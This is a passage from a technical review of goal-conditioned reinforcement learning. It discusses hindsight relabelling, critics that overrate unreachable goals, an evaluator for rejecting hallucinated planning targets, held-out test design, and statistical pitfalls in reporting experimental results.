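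Another approach is to plan a chain of subgoals and aim for the next one. Its success depends heavily on the choice of hindsight goals. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) trains a critic that receives both the final goal and a subgoal, and compares three ways of choosing the subgoal during training. HER's "future" strategy had the lowest success and learned in only one of the mazes. Picking a subgoal from the current plan worked better. Training on all the subgoals in the plan worked at least as well as picking one, but needed more computation. The actor relies on the critic's values for planned subgoals, so the critic has to be accurate on them.

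### Goals that look close but are out of reach

If the arm pushes a block off the table onto a lower shelf and can't get it back, "future" relabelling gives the later transitions only goals on the shelf. The critic never learns what happens when the block is on the shelf and the goal is on the table, so it has to extrapolate from similar cases. It may wrongly rate a table position 5 cm away as easy to reach.

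The transitions that HER does not relabel give some protection, because they keep the commanded goal even when the agent misses it. But they cover only that goal, and a planner may need to evaluate many others. Plain GCSL, which *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* extends, lacks this protection.

In an ant maze where the agent has to start by moving away from its goal, Wang and colleagues found that a 4-layer critic gave high values to positions near the start, apparently because they were close to the goal in a straight line, though a wall stood in between. A 64-layer critic's values followed the shape of the maze. The agent could reach that goal by a detour, but the same kind of error would make an impossible goal look close. A critic constrained to behave like a distance could spread the error, since one falsely short distance to one state lowers the upper limit on the estimated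 distance to everything near that state.

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, study this problem in agents that use a generative model to propose intermediate targets. They separate three cases:

- The agent can reach the target from where it is.
- The target is impossible anywhere, such as a picture of the game with no agent in it.
- The target is a real state that the agent can no longer reach. In their test game, the agent collects a sword and a shield to fight a monster and can't put either down, so it can't return to a state in which it has neither.

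In that game, about 3% of the generator's targets were impossible and another 5% were out of reach from the current state. Even these small shares matter when a planner chooses the best of many proposals. With 20 independent proposals, there is an 81% chance that at least one is unreachable, and an over-optimistic estimate could lead the planner to choose it.

Zhao and colleagues add a separate evaluator that learns how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. Like Kaelbling's update, it adds 1 to the estimate for the next state, but it counts the distance as infinite if the episode ends without arrival. For an unreachable target, repeated updates push the estimate ever higher, but only if that target appears in the training data. They therefore mix three sources of hindsight targets:

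| Share | Source of the target | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any state in the same episode, earlier or later | Short distances |
| 25% | Any state from past episodes on the same task | Long distances, and real states now out of reach |
| 25% | The generator's own proposals | Impossible targets that the planner may propose |

The agents trained on 50 versions of the game and were tested on new ones, with 20 seeds. For a planner called Skipper, the evaluator's estimates had significantly smaller errors than Skipper's own on both kinds of unreachable target. With the evaluator, Skipper chose such targets less often and succeeded more often on the new versions. The method also helped LEAP, a planner that builds a chain of subgoals and fails if one of them is impossible. It helped Dyna, which trains on imagined transitions, by discarding those whose next state had less than a 5% estimated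 chance of following in one step.

The 50/25/25 mixture is a sensible default but was not the best in every test. For Skipper in the sword-and-shield game, an even split between same-episode and past-episode states worked best. Without the sword and shield, no real state becomes unreachable in this way, and an even split between same-episode states and generator proposals worked best. Every distant or impossible target takes training time from the nearby ones that the agent needs most. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, calls blind trust in generated targets a common failure and a safety risk. The evidence comes from small grid worlds, where the researchers could compute the true distances. They also added the evaluator to DreamerV2, a larger agent that learns from images, but lacked the computing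 power for full results.

### Holding goals out of training

A test of generalisation needs goals that differ from the training goals in a known way, and relabelling makes this harder to ensure. If the program stops commanding a goal but the agent reaches it by accident, HER will still train on it. The program therefore has to filter test goals out of the hindsight goals as well as the commanded ones.

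| What is new | What to withhold from training | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A nearby goal | Small patches of the goal space, from both commanded and hindsight goals | Success inside the patches and just outside them |
| A distant goal | Every start-goal pair more than a set number of steps apart, including pairs that relabelling creates | Success at each distance beyond the limit |
| A start-goal pair | Any episode that goes from A to C, keeping those from A to B and from B to C | Success from A to C, with open and closed tests reported separately |
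| A definition of success | One type of goal, such as position and rotation together | Success on that type, with a separate check for each part |
| An unreachable goal | Nothing, but include goals known to be impossible | How often the critic rates an impossible goal as closer than a reachable one |

For the third row, it helps to report whether training included the start and goal as a pair but no route between them. In the box game, DQN's random hindsight goals probably included diagonal pairs, although the agent had never been commanded to make those trips. The test is harder for a method that never trains on such pairs.

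### Running the comparison

The main result should be a success curve for each kind of goal, plotted once against environment steps and once against computing time on the same hardware. Both plots are needed because methods differ in computing time per step. LEO completes about 660 million steps in the time a single-goal learner takes to complete a billion. On full Craftax, LEO's performance had levelled off by about 500 million steps, so it should still lead there when methods are compared by computing time. In the larger ant maze, LEO and HER perform equally well for the same number of steps, but HER performs better for the same computing time.

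Equal tuning matters here as much as it does for selection rules, and it can take many steps. Matthews and colleagues tried 100 random settings each for PPO, PQN and LEO, at 200 million steps per setting. That is 20 billion steps per method, 20 times as many as a billion-step final run, so tuning steps should be reported alongside any claim about sample efficiency. Dual LEO started from the best of these settings and was then tuned further, which gave it a small advantage. Settings should be chosen on goals that are not in the final test.

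Five seeds are enough to detect large differences between methods but too few to detect small ones. If two methods are equally good, all five runs of one will beat all five of the other about once in 126 comparisons. Over 12 independent tasks, the chance of seeing this at least once is 9%. The number of test episodes also limits precision. With 100 episodes and a true success rate of 50%, each measured success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

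Relabelling and replay selection need separate tests, because testing them only in combination doesn't show which one helped. The smallest useful design has four agents: one with neither, one with only relabelling, one with only the selection rule, and one with both. All four should have the same practice goals, network size and number of updates. If the full method also changes how the agent explores, training all four from one shared buffer, as Wang and colleagues did for deep and shallow networks, shows how much of the gain comes from better data.

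Several common ways of reporting results can mislead:

- **Narrow error bands.** Matthews and colleagues shade one standard error over five seeds, Liu and colleagues shade one standard deviation over five, and Zhao and colleagues use 95% intervals over 20. If five runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, one standard error is 4.5 points and a 95% interval reaches 12.4 points either way. The same data can look decisive or inconclusive.
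- **Averages over overlapping goals.** CraftaxGC counts standing to the left of, right of, above and below a cow as four goals, and carrying one to nine saplings as nine. An agent can raise its average by mastering a few easy skills, so results should also be grouped by skill.
- **Trimmed averages without the individual runs.** Bortkiewicz and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. It is less sensitive to luck, but it can hide the one run in five that failed completely.
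- **The best checkpoint.** The best checkpoint of a run is partly a lucky one, like the first crossing in time-to-threshold. The last part of the curve is a safer guide, as long as the researchers fix its length in advance.
- **Success on training goals presented as generalisation.** DQN's training success in the box game says little about the four-box test, where it never succeeded.
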